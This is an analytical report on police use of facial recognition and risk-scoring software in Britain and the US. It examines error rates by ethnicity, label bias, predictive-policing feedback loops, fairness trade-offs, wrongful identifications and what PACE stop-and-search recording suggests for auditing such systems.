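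An average error rate doesn't show whether the same people are wrongly matched again and again. Imagine that 1,000 people each walk past a camera 50 times and the software raises 500 false alerts, a rate of 1%. If the alerts fall at random, about 400 people will have at least one, and only about 14 will have more than two. If they all fall on ten people whose faces the software repeatedly mismatches, each of the ten will have 50, though the overall rate is still 1%. Repeated error is a strong reason to require reporting, but PACE's published totals are a poor model for it because they count searches, not people. To reveal repeated errors, a force would have to report how many people it had wrongly matched more than once.

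### Motive and knowledge

An inquiry can ask whether a constable dislikes Black teenagers, but a similarity score has no motive to investigate, and in some legal systems that matters a great deal. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) explains that the American constitution bars officials from acting with a "discriminatory purpose". Some American statutes, mainly on jobs and housing, also cover unjustified effects. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma for promotion, because the rule kept out Black employees and had little to do with the work. The company's motive was irrelevant. British law covers unjustified effects more widely, through the Equality Act. In the *Bridges* case of 2020, the Court of Appeal faulted South Wales Police for not doing enough to find out whether its face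 recognition software was biased.

A model's lack of motive strengthens the case for keeping records. A remark in a police van can reveal an officer's prejudice, but a model's bias may not show at all without figures. The lack of motive also shifts attention to the people who choose the model's settings. Liberty Investigates describes the threshold reversal of 2024 as the result of successful lobbying to use a system that police knew to be biased. After police chiefs learned of the bias that September, the disparity was no longer only a product fault, because senior officers had decided to accept it. A dated test report establishes what they knew and when, much as a search record fixes an officer's grounds before anyone can embellish them.

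If liability depends on knowledge, though, forces have a reason not to test their models. Avon and Somerset Police says that an ethics group reviews each of its data science projects, but the group has never met. A spokesperson said this was because "no model has been produced for which potential ethical issues have been identified". It is unclear who would have identified such issues if the group did not meet. A compulsory test would remove the incentive to avoid finding out.

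The two sources of disparity can also combine. Oswald, McCartney and colleagues warn in *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement* that officers could become the "long arm of the algorithm". If a phone app wrongly matches a woman to a wanted person's photograph, the officer may sincerely suspect her and have an objective basis for doing so. Her search record would then show reasonable grounds and hide the software's mistake, unless the form had a place to record that a match had prompted the search.

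### False matches per head

The harm that software does to a group depends on its error rate for that group and on how often police use it on them. The table uses a hypothetical one million White people and one million Black people, and covers only searches for people who are not on file. The first two rows use Cognitec's laboratory error rates at a threshold of 0.8, 0.04% for White subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects.

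| Scenario | White: searches | White: wrong results | Black: searches | Black: wrong results | Ratio per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal use, Cognitec's rates | 10,000 | 4 | 10,000 | 550 | 137.5 |
| Three times the use, Cognitec's rates | 10,000 | 4 | 30,000 | 1,650 | 412.5 |
| Three times the use, 0.04% for both | 10,000 | 4 | 30,000 | 12 | 3 |
| Three times the use, 5.5% for both | 10,000 | 550 | 30,000 | 1,650 | 3 |

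The ratio per head is the ratio of the search rates multiplied by the ratio of the error rates. Making the error rates equal removes only the software's contribution, so the threefold gap in search rates remains. Whether that gap is justified depends on why police search for one group more often, which no test of the software can establish.

Equal error rates can also describe very different systems. In the last two rows, the software has the same error rate for both groups, but it returns 16 wrong results in one row and 2,200 in the other. A force could equalise the rates by making its software worse for White people, which would benefit nobody.

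The ratio of 137.5 is much less certain than it looks because the standard error of the White rate is as large as the rate itself. The true ratio could easily be half as big or several times bigger. The number of wrong results is more certain. The 95% range for the Black rate is about 2.6% to 8.4%, or roughly 260 to 840 wrong results in 10,000 searches.

"Per head" is also a simplification, because the person at risk is the stranger whose photograph the software returns. The laboratory's results show that error rates and the choice of searches both affect who is wrongly returned. When the laboratory gave equal weight to searches for Asian, Black and White women and men, at a threshold of 0.7, Black women were 37% of the wrong top candidates and White men were 4%. Weighting the searches to match arrests reduced Black women's share to 9%, because police arrest few Black women. That share is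 still higher than their share of arrests, mainly because of the software.

### Risk scores and recorded arrests

Risk scores are harder to audit than face matches because the label, the recorded outcome a model learns from, is usually an arrest or conviction rather than the offence itself. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, points out that American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Many people recorded as law-abiding may therefore have offended without being caught.

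If police catch reoffenders in one group more often than in another, a model trained on police records will reproduce that disparity. Suppose 30% of the people in each of two groups reoffend within two years, and police catch 40% of the reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other. The records will show reoffending rates of 12% and 18%. A model that predicts those records perfectly will give the more heavily policed group scores that are 50% higher on average, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. An auditor who checks the scores against the same records will find no error.

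This makes PACE a much weaker precedent for risk scores. A duty to publish errors for each ethnic group could produce reassuring figures about a model that had copied an old disparity. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this problem label bias and see no easy solution, since arrests and convictions are usually the only outcomes anyone can observe. They note that some developers predict arrests for violence instead, because those seem to depend less on where police look. The problem is worst for drug offences, where arrests depend heavily on whom officers search.

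The prison and probation service's Offender Assessment System (OASys) is Britain's best-known risk score. According to Statewatch, it covers more than 250,000 people a year. Computer Weekly quotes Sobanan Narenthiran of Breakthrough Social Enterprise, who argues that structural racism "may be coded into OASys risk scores". This is plausible, but measuring it would require evidence of offending that does not come from the police.

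Avon and Somerset Police went further than most forces, creating at least 23 models, according to Wilding and Burgess, including scores for burglary, domestic abuse and failing to appear in court. Its Offender Management App was designed to hold data on about 300,000 people. According to the force's figures from July 2025, the app's model identifies one in three of the people who go on to offend, and three in four of the people it flags do go on to offend. For more than three years, fewer than one in ten of the people flagged by a burglary model went on to offend, though the force says it never deployed that model.

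Missing data can hurt the people a model is meant to protect. The two models for exploited children originally used council records such as school absence and housing support. Police later ran them on police data alone, because they wanted one system for five council areas and could not reach data-sharing agreements with all five. One member of staff said that recent victims of sexual offences then scored below people who had committed burglaries. Another told the reviewers that girls known to be exploited by criminals "don't come up".

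### Feedback loops in crime prediction

A map that predicts crime can also change the data it learns from. Police patrol the areas it flags and record the crimes they see there, but not the crimes they would have seen elsewhere. The new records then make the flagged areas look more dangerous.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this with an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in area A and black balls for those in area B. Each day, police draw a ball to decide which area to patrol, then put it back. If they see a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. When crime is equal in the two areas, the final mix depends on luck and on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start, so police never learn that it is equal.

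The result is worse when the areas differ even slightly. If police have a 10% chance of seeing a crime in A and an 11% chance in B, they eventually send every patrol to B, although a fair division would send B just over half. The difference compounds, much as a savings account earning 11% interest pulls further ahead of one earning 10% each year until it holds almost all the money in the two accounts.

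Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn on data from Oakland, California, simulating how patrols would be split between the two areas with the most recorded incidents. They estimated drug use from public health surveys, which do not depend on where police patrol. Based on those estimates, the area with the most incidents should have received 57% of the patrols, but in the simulation it ended up with all of them. Lum and Isaac had found the same tendency in 2016, when they simulated the commercial system PredPol with the same Oakland data.

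The loop weakens when residents report crimes, because those reports do not depend on where the patrols are. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports cannot remove the distortion entirely, but their formula suggests that it can be small. With crime rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, and equal weight on reported and discovered crimes, B receives 53.6% of the patrols instead of the correct 52.4%. If discovered crimes have 90% of the weight, B receives 62%. In their simulation, however, PredPol still seemed prone to runaway feedback with many public reports in the data. The benefit of reports also depends on residents of both areas reporting crime equally readily. The danger is therefore greatest for offences that officers discover mainly by looking for them, such as carrying drugs or knives, which are the usual targets of stop and search.

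A simple correction is to discard a share of the crimes officers discover in each area, equal to the share of their time they spend there, before updating the model. If police spend 90% of their time in one area and 10% in another, they discard 90% of the crimes officers discover in the first and 10% of those in the second. In the simulations, this brought patrols close to the true crime rates. To do this, a force must record where its patrols went and whether an officer discovered each crime or a member of the public reported it. PACE is a good precedent for requiring police to record how they got their information, and an error rate cannot replace that record.

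It is harder to say how far such loops operate in Britain. Amnesty International UK (2025), in *Automated Racism*, found that almost three-quarters of forces try to predict crime, and argued that their systems "have been built with discriminatory data". Search records partly support this argument, because the disparity in searches is large and officers' choices seem to explain some of it. But biased data shows only that a system could inherit a disparity. To measure how much it has inherited, researchers would need to compare its predictions with crime that police did not discover, perhaps using surveys of victims. Kent Police, the first British force to try PredPol, gave it up after finding it "challenging" to show that the system reduced crime, and a force with that difficulty is unlikely to know whether its predictions amplify an existing bias.

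American police have connected predictions to stops more directly. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page quoted an investigation by 404 Media into secretive US Border Patrol units that analyse people's financial activity and pass intelligence to local police, who then pull over drivers "not suspected of any specific crime". If those stops feed back into the analysis, the units' past choices will influence their later ones, since drivers they never picked out will have no stops on file.

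### Fairness measures that conflict

Even with perfect labels, a risk score cannot satisfy every reasonable test of fairness. This became famous through a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as White defendants to have a high score. The developer replied, also correctly, that a high score meant the same thing for both groups, because the same share of high-scoring defendants in each group went on to reoffend.

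Chouldechova showed why they had to disagree. Let *p* be the base rate, which is the share of a group that reoffends. Let precision be the share of flagged people who reoffend, and let the miss rate be the share of reoffenders whom the score fails to flag. Then:

false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

The formula follows from counting. A group of *N* people contains *Np* reoffenders, and the score correctly flags *Np*(1 − miss rate) of them. Given that number, the precision determines how many people the score wrongly flags. Dividing the number wrongly flagged by the *N*(1 − *p*) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

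In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. If a score had a precision of 60% and a miss rate of 40% for both groups, its false positive rate would be 42% for Black defendants and 26% for White defendants. This gap would arise even if the software had no prejudice. To equalise COMPAS's false positive rates while keeping its precision equal for both groups, the court would have to accept missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended.

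*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a more general result for scores that are probabilities, starting from three conditions. The first, calibration, requires that in each group 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend, and likewise for every other score. The second requires that people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and the third requires the same for people who do not reoffend.

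In the proof, *y* is the average score of reoffenders and *x* is the average score of everyone else. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, *p*, so *p* = *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*, and therefore *x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*). With the Broward base rates, *x* must equal 1.04(1 − *y*) for one group and 0.64(1 − *y*) for the other. Both equations can hold only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which means perfect prediction. The only other way to meet all three conditions is for the two groups to have the same base rate. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that coming close to meeting all three requires coming close to one of these two cases.

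The theorem applies to people as well as to software. If constables wrote down a probability before every search, their estimates would be subject to the same conflict. A model differs in that its scores are on file for someone to check.

The theorem does help expose weak audits. Avon and Somerset Police had a "bias check app" that compared the average risk scores of White people and people of colour and found no significant difference. Eticas, an auditing firm that reviewed the data for the journalists, objected that this did not test whether the model produced discriminatory outcomes. The theorem supports a stronger objection. If a score is calibrated, its average for each group equals that group's recorded rate of offending. Unless the two groups had the same recorded rate, equal averages would mean that the scores were miscalibrated for at least one of them.

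### The objection to comparing error rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel go further, arguing that differences in error rates are a poor sign of discrimination. Their argument rests on infra-marginality, the same problem that undermines the outcome test for searches. Suppose a hypothetical model knows everyone's true risk of reoffending and flags anyone whose risk is above 50%. In group A, 500 people have a 60% risk and 500 have a 20% risk. In group B, the numbers are 200 and 800.

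The model flags 500 people in group A, including 200 of the 600 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 33%. It flags 200 people in group B, including 80 of the 720 who do not reoffend, a rate of 11%. Group A's rate is three times group B's, even though the model's estimate for each person is the best possible and the same standard applies to everyone. To equalise the rates, police could flag another 200 people in group B who have only a 20% risk, or ignore about 330 people in group A who have a 60% risk, but neither option seems fairer.

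Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply the same threshold to everyone. For example, if preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining somebody does harm, the threshold should be 50%. This assumes that a mistake harms everyone equally, which they acknowledge may be false. It probably is false in policing, where a fourth fruitless stop in a month is likely to do more damage than a first, both to the person and to a neighbourhood's trust in the police. Chouldechova is more willing to give up equal precision, at least in some cases, because the harm from unequal false positive rates falls on people who never reoffend.

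The argument is a strong objection to demanding equal error rates from risk scores, but a weak objection to publishing results for each group. Corbett-Davies and Goel's own best example is a problem that nobody could have found without breaking down outcomes by sex. Women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, so a court that treated equal scores alike would be too harsh on women. Wisconsin uses separate tools for women and men for this reason.

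The objection has much less force against face matching. A person with a 60% risk of reoffending who happens not to reoffend was still reasonable to flag, but a person either is or is not the man in a CCTV image. Cognitec's software returned strangers for Black women about 100 times as often as for White women because it was worse at telling Black women apart. Corbett-Davies and Goel discuss a similar failure in commercial programs that struggled to classify the gender of dark-skinned people, and suggest that the developers may have used too few dark-skinned faces.

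The conflict between fairness measures also shrinks as face recognition improves. Suppose software finds 99% of the people who are on file and wrongly matches 1% of those who aren't. If 60% of the searches for one group are for people on file, under 1% of that group's matches will be wrong. If only 10% of the searches for another group are, about 8% of its matches will be wrong, even though the software's error rates are the same for both groups. If the false positive rate falls to 0.01%, fewer than one match in 1,000 will be wrong for either group. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem requires perfect prediction for the measures to agree when groups differ in this way. Better face recognition software can get close to that, but a forecast of what somebody will do over the next two years cannot.

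Part of the objection still applies here. If one group has more photographs in the database, or its probe images come from worse cameras, the error rates could differ even if the software distinguishes both groups' faces equally well. The National Physical Laboratory controlled for both, but a force that publishes error rates from its own searches will also have to report the make-up of its database and the quality of its images.

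## Deployment logs, inspections and wrongful identifications

### Live cameras in London

In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police's live cameras scanned 3,147,436 faces and raised 2,077 alerts, as Connor Jones reported in *Scotland Yard can keep using live facial recognition on people in London* (2026). The deployments led to 962 arrests. According to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, the system wrongly flagged ten people, eight of them Black. Officers did not stop four of them and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each.

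The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* puts the false alert rate at 0.0003% of faces scanned, or about three per million. The ten false alerts made up about 0.5% of all alerts. South West Londoner, a local news site, reports that false alerts fell from 87.5% of all alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025.

Higher thresholds probably explain much of the improvement. The Metropolitan Police now uses a threshold of at least 0.6 and typically 0.64, according to its *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. Mansfield's laboratory results implied one false alert per 6,000 passers-by at a threshold of 0.6 with a watchlist of 10,000, which would have meant more than 500 false alerts in a year with this many passers-by. The force has also moved to a newer version of the software, so the logs cannot show how much of the improvement comes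 from the threshold.

On these figures, the live system rarely leads officers to stop the wrong person. Six people had a short conversation with an officer because of a software error, while about 78,000 searches in London ended in no further action in the year to February 2025. But the false alert rate counts only software errors, so it leaves out stops that follow a correct alert. Police put some people on watchlists to check that they are obeying court orders. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. The other 27 stops do not count as false alerts.

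Later figures are less complete. In April 2026 the force's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, said that more than three million faces had passed the cameras "last year", producing 12 false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. He gave no ethnic breakdown of the 12. The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, in *Facial recognition fight support the appeal*, put the number of faces scanned at 4.2 million. The false alert rate was about three or four per million faces, depending on which total is right.

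The Metropolitan Police ran cameras on lampposts and other street fixtures in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026. More than 470,000 people passed them and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* adds that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the same period a year earlier. Without comparing Croydon with a similar area that had no cameras, nobody can tell how much of that fall the cameras caused.

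Rail police in London spent £320,000 on a trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology (Liang, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, 2026). At Croydon's rate, that many faces would have led to about 180 arrests. The rail police had about as few false matches per face as the Metropolitan Police, so a low false match rate doesn't show whether the cameras are worth using.

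### Eight false alerts out of ten

The Metropolitan Police said that the eight false alerts for Black people came from "a very small sample size" and that any demographic imbalance was not statistically significant. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch called the figure "disturbing". Neither side can calculate an error rate for Black people, because nobody knows how many walked past the cameras. The system deletes unmatched faces immediately, and nobody records their ethnicity.

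The table shows what the rates would be under three assumptions about the crowd. The last column gives a 95% range for the ratio, which is wide because there were only ten errors.

| Black share of people scanned | False alerts per million Black people | False alerts per million others | Ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.7 | 0.8 | 16 | 3.2 to 155 |
| 40% | 6.4 | 1.1 | 6 | 1.2 to 58 |
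| 60% | 4.2 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 0.5 to 26 |

The imbalance would not be significant at the usual 5% level only if Black people made up at least 44% of those scanned. They make up about 13.5% of London's residents, and no borough comes close to 44%. The crowd at a camera may differ considerably from the local population, so the force could still be right, but it would need to count the crowd to show this. Observers could do so for a sample of deployments, much as Home Office researchers filmed the people available to be stopped and searched in 2000.

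Even a proven imbalance might come from the make-up of the watchlist rather than the software. Researchers could not check this afterwards because, according to the government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*, police destroy the list after every operation.

Collecting enough data to detect bias would take years. Suppose 40% of the people scanned are Black and they face twice the risk of a false alert that others do. Researchers would need about 65 false alerts to have an 80% chance of detecting the disparity. At ten a year in London, that would take more than six years. The fewer mistakes the software makes, the less a force can learn about bias from its own logs, so there is good reason to keep testing the software in laboratories even if forces publish every error.

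Small deployments provide even less evidence. A government log, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, covers cameras at the ferry port of Holyhead. In one three-day operation covering ten sailings, the system scanned 2,038 faces and raised no alerts. The log lists the incorrect alert rate as 0, but zero errors in 2,038 scans is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.15%, above the College of Policing's limit of 0.1%. The log has columns for the threshold, the watchlist and the number of interventions, but none for ethnicity.

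Logs also omit wanted people whom the cameras failed to recognise. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues point out that once police delete a watchlist, nobody can independently assess how they compiled it or whether the operation missed anyone. They cite Equality and Human Rights Commission evidence that the number of people identified averaged 0.06% of the watchlist, or six people for a list of 10,000. This figure supports their question about whether officers would achieve more by using the time differently, but it doesn't measure accuracy, since most people on a list were presumably nowhere near the camera.

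Deleting watchlists protects the privacy of the people on them, but a force could still record totals by ethnicity, age and sex without keeping anyone's name or face.

### The Essex pause

Four of the six people misidentified in the Cambridge researchers' Chelmsford trial were Black. Chance alone would produce an imbalance at least that large about 4% of the time. The trial recorded fewer errors than London's deployment logs, but it is better evidence about the software because the researchers knew who was in the crowd.

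Essex Police suspended its cameras before the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) audited the force. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) says that the force had identified "potential accuracy and bias risks" and that the ICO was still working with the force to address them. According to Biometric Update, the pause became public only when the ICO published its audit.

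Nothing in the regulator's account suggests that anyone ordered Essex to stop. The force had results for different ethnic groups, and it acted on them. Supporters of subgroup reporting hope other forces would do the same, but one force's response cannot show how others would react. A force could also avoid having to respond to such results by never allowing a study.

### Phone scans in South Wales

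When officers use a phone app, they choose whom to scan, so a disparity can arise before the software does anything. South Wales Police scanned 257 adults and 14 children this way in 2025, including two children under ten. People from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those scanned, compared with about 7% of residents and 11% of people arrested, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

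The disparity ratio is about 4.2 when measured against residents and about 2.6 when measured against arrests. Arrests look like the fairer benchmark because most of the scans were of people suspected of a crime, unlawfully at large or in breach of bail. But officers choose whom to arrest, so if they arrest people from ethnic minorities too readily, this comparison will understate the disparity. Chance is unlikely to explain the disparity. If the 24% covers all 271 people, it represents about 65 of them, with a margin of error of about five percentage points.

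There may be other explanations. For example, officers often use the app when someone refuses to give their name, and people who distrust the police may be more likely to refuse. Data on the reasons for scans in each ethnic group would help to test this, as would the share of scans in each group that found a match. That share would work like a find rate and have the same weaknesses.

No laboratory test could have revealed this disparity. PACE is a close precedent because when an officer singles someone out for a search, a record of the reason and the person's ethnicity makes it possible to look for a pattern.

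Big Brother Watch had to use a freedom of information request to get the figures from South Wales Police. The force accepted that the figures raised "concerns about disproportionality" and said it was reviewing its approach.

### The inspection of retrospective searches

After the National Physical Laboratory found bias in the Cognitec software, the Home Office asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which assesses police forces, to inspect retrospective searching. According to the Home Office's summary of the test, the Forensic Science Regulator would support the inspection, and the National Police Chiefs' Council backed it. In *Police* (2026), a written answer to Parliament dated 25 March, policing minister Sarah Jones said inspectors would examine whether retrospective searches had led, or were likely to have led, to wrongful arrests.

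The inspectorate reported in November 2026. CaraComp, which sells face recognition software, connects the inspectors' findings with 291,341 police searches in its article *Facial recognition technology* (2026). If that is an annual total, it is 15% higher than the figure for 2024. CaraComp advises police to treat a match only as a lead. It recommends that they look for other evidence (such as where the person was at the time), ask a second trained person to compare the faces, and record what they checked.

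The second opinion is useful only if the second person does not know what the first decided. Without the written record, an inspector reading the file a year later cannot tell whether anybody looked for other evidence before the arrest.

Inspectors can follow a match from the search to the arrest and beyond, which published totals don't allow. But they can read only a limited number of files. If they read 300 and found no wrongful arrests, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or about 2,900 people across 291,341 searches. If the true rate were one in 10,000, about 29 people would have been wrongly arrested, and a sample of 300 files would have a 97% chance of missing them all.

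The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found evidence of 81 positive matches from 4,006 facial searches, or 2%. Of the matches, 57 came from the Police National Database and 24 from the database that British police use for child abuse images. Police Scotland had no specific policy for such searches.

Before the threshold changed in 2024, the national software returned a possible match in 56% of searches. The Scottish figure, which combines two databases, is much lower partly because it counts only results that police recorded as matches or leads. Still, such a large gap suggests that operators reject most of the faces the software returns. That is somewhat reassuring about the human check, but it does not show how many accepted matches were wrong.

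### The Information Commissioner's audits

The Information Commissioner's Office audited police use of face recognition for data protection, starting with South Wales and Gwent. ICO (2025) stressed that the results did not give every force a "green light". The office later audited Essex's use of live cameras and Leicestershire's retrospective searches. These audits examine how a force governs its use of face recognition and do not test the technology in detail.

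By August 2026 it had covered five forces and made 107 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. It found that compliance "remains inconsistent overall". Forces needed clearer senior oversight, better training and better records of whose data they used and where it came from. They also needed to make sure they took images for retrospective searches from appropriate sources and did not keep them too long.

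Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* also reports that forces complied better when using live cameras than when running retrospective searches. Live cameras attract most of the protests and court cases, and forces have had to write detailed policies for them. Retrospective searches happen at a desk, and the person whose photograph comes up usually doesn't know about the search.

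The auditors also told forces to check that their systems are accurate and to reduce the risk of bias. Such an audit can show that a force never made those checks, but it cannot measure the bias. A regulator also depends on what officials tell it. Sarah Jones disclosed in January 2026 that the Home Office had received the laboratory's initial findings on the national database in March 2024. When the ICO announced the South Wales and Gwent results in August 2025, the Home Office had known of potential bias for 17 months without telling the ICO.

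### From a wrong match to police action

On 23 February 2024, live facial recognition cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson to a photograph of his brother, who was on a police watchlist. Thompson, a Black Londoner, volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that supports young people affected by violence. *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the High Court of Justice's summary of his later court case, records that officers questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. According to Big Brother Watch, he had shown them several identity documents, and they checked him for scars and tattoos. The stop lasted more than 20 minutes.

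Brothers often look alike, which makes the software's mistake easier to understand than the length of the stop. According to *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026), the brother was on bail on suspicion of causing grievous bodily harm to Thompson himself. Thompson's name should therefore have been in the case file as the alleged victim. The officers seem to have trusted the alert more than the documents in front of them, which left Thompson to prove that he was somebody else. They did not arrest him, so a count of wrongful arrests would leave him out.

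Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, began a legal challenge in May 2024. That September the force adopted a new policy, which removed broad watchlist categories such as "associates" of other people on the list. The High Court considered only the new policy. On 21 April 2026 it dismissed the claim, ruling that the policy set clear enough limits on where police could use the cameras and whom they could look for. Thompson said he would seek to appeal. The force paid him a settlement for damages.

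Rowley said the judgment showed that "fairness, accuracy and accountability were part of the design from the beginning". That is a generous reading, because the force rewrote its policy after Thompson and Carlo sued. The court did not decide whether the cameras were necessary. The claimants did not bring a challenge under the Public Sector Equality Duty, and the judges said only that the arguments and evidence before them did not show that discrimination made the policy unlawful.

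How the force chooses locations also deserves more scrutiny than it received. Page explains that the force divides London into hexagons and scores each one using three years of crime data. Police may use the cameras in the highest-scoring quarter of hexagons in each command area, which count as crime hotspots. The claimants argued that this could concentrate cameras in areas with large ethnic minority populations. This concern is reasonable because recorded crime depends partly on where police have looked for it. The force could test it by comparing the ethnic makeup of the people who live in the chosen hexagons, or preferably of those who walk through them, with that of the rest of London.

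Alvi Choudhury was the man in Wilding and Booth's account who was arrested over a burglary 100 miles away. His case began with a retrospective search, so he was not there to show his documents when an operator compared the faces. A wrong match can lead to an arrest only if the operator and the investigating officer both miss the mistake, or if somebody skips a check. Asking where Choudhury had been on the day of the burglary might have prevented his arrest, which came after the laboratory's report on Cognitec, while the Home Office was expressing confidence in the human checks.

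An arrest in Detroit shows how other evidence can appear to support a facial recognition match. In January 2020, police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, over watches stolen from a shop. Software had matched a blurred image from the shop's security camera to his old driving licence photograph. A detective showed a line-up of six photographs, including that one, to a security contractor who had watched the footage but not seen the theft in person. She picked Williams, and police held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

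The line-up mostly repeated the software's match, though it looked like a second piece of evidence. Software selects people because they resemble the person in the image, so a witness who compares the same image with six photographs is likely to choose the same face.

In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. Again, a photographic line-up had followed a face recognition match, and prosecutors dropped the case the following month. In 2024 the city settled Williams's lawsuit for $300,000 and agreed that police would no longer arrest anyone because of a match alone, or because of a line-up that followed directly from one. The settlement also required police to review cases going back to 2017 in which they had used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

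### Who counts the mistakes

British MPs and peers have repeatedly asked the Home Office about the number of mistakes. In January 2026, an MP asked whether anyone had estimated how many misidentifications the bias in the national database might have caused. Sarah Jones replied by acknowledging the risk of bias and describing the testing. In February, she told Parliament that the department had set no threshold for an acceptable proportion of misidentifications by live cameras. It had also not assessed the case for a scheme to compensate people whom the cameras wrongly identified.

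On 19 March, Lord Alton, who chairs Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, put the question more directly in a letter to the Home Secretary, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026). He asked how the Home Office keeps track of people arrested because of face recognition who turn out to have been misidentified, and how many such cases there had been. He wrote after Liberty, a human rights organisation, told him about alleged wrongful arrests of men from ethnic minorities, including Choudhury's.

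Lord Alton also asked whether police were still using the biased algorithm, and whether any rule would restrict them to settings at which the replacement algorithm had shown no significant bias. The committee wanted a reply by 13 April, but the minister's letter, published as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Correspondence from the Minister of State for Policing Crime* (2026), is dated 11 May. By then she had told Parliament that the inspectorate would look into wrongful arrests. An inspection can estimate the number of wrongful arrests in one period, but it would not provide a running count.

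The information needed to count wrongful identifications is spread across several records. A search log can show that the software returned a face and an operator accepted it, while the arrest appears in a custody record. Police may discover the mistake weeks later, and an officer who closes the case for lack of evidence may never record that the match was wrong. The person arrested may not know that software was involved, and so have no reason to complain about it.

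The public therefore hears mainly about people who found out what had happened and pursued it. Their cases show how a wrong match gets past the people meant to catch it, but the number of known cases is a poor guide to the total. Thompson could tell at once that a camera had caused his stop, but someone arrested at home months after a crime may not be able to tell what led to the arrest.

Wrongful identifications would be easier to count if the custody record had a box to show that a face match had contributed to the arrest. A force could then list those arrests and check the ones that ended without a charge. Somebody would still have to read the files, as Detroit's police agreed to do, because police sometimes release a correctly identified person when the evidence is too weak.

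## Whether compulsory recording and publication change conduct

PACE is a stronger precedent if its recording duty changed how police searched people. The duty could reduce the number of searches, improve the grounds for them or narrow the gap between ethnic groups, without necessarily doing all three. Parliament imposed it on every force in England and Wales, so nobody could compare forces that had to record searches with forces that did not. The evidence comes from fieldwork with officers, inspections of search forms, and comparisons over time and with other countries.

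### Searches by consent

For years officers could avoid recording a search by asking for consent. If the person agreed, the officer needed no legal power, and so did not need grounds or have to fill in a form. *Under-regulated and unaccountable* (Lennon and Murray, 2016) quotes an officer from a 1990 study who said that many people were unsure whether they could refuse: "And then we, sort of, bamboozle them into allowing us to search". The 1990 study concluded that PACE had little effect on what many officers did and mostly made police work look acceptable. The government banned consent searches of children in 1990 and of everyone else in 2003, 17 years after the PACE powers came into use.

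Supervisors were meant to catch poor searches by reading the forms. Research on a northern force in 1991 found that supervisors paid only limited attention to officers and search records (noted in Bland, 2005, *Understanding Police Reform*).

The unrecorded searches also make it impossible to tell from the early totals whether PACE reduced searching. A rise could mean that officers were searching more people, or only that they were recording more of their searches.

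### Stops without a search

Bland was part of a Home Office team that tested Macpherson's proposal to record every stop, including those without a search. From November 1999 to April 2000, researchers went out with patrols in the pilot areas and watched 138 encounters that officers should have recorded. Officers completed a form on the spot in 23% of them and made no record in about 70%. They recorded more than half of the searches but only 22% of the other stops. The team checked the forms the pilot areas had sent in and found likely matches for only five of the unrecorded encounters.

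Whether an officer made a record often depended on how the person behaved. Two officers pulled over an Asian driver who was on his phone and not wearing a seatbelt. He apologised, and they let him go without completing a form. One of them told the researcher that the stop warranted a form, and he would have completed one if the man had denied the offence or argued. Other officers used forms to collect intelligence on people they already knew. One said he would record a known criminal, "but Joe Bloggs, a good bloke, wouldn't bother".

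Bland argues that the form made matters worse by turning friendly encounters into formal ones and by raising the subject of race. His evidence shows more clearly that officers disliked the form than that the public did. Officers told him that asking people their ethnicity caused friction, but in 34 cases where researchers saw an officer ask, 20 people had no obvious reaction and three were hostile.

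Selective recording can also distort the disparity ratio. According to Statewatch's *Re-interpreting stop and search statistics*, the Home Office argued in the late 1990s that officers left searches of White people unrecorded more often than searches of Black people. Suppose police search Black people at three times the rate for White people, but record 80% of the searches of Black people and 60% of the searches of White people. The published ratio would be 4. If officers recorded every search, the ratio would fall to 3 without any change in how they searched.

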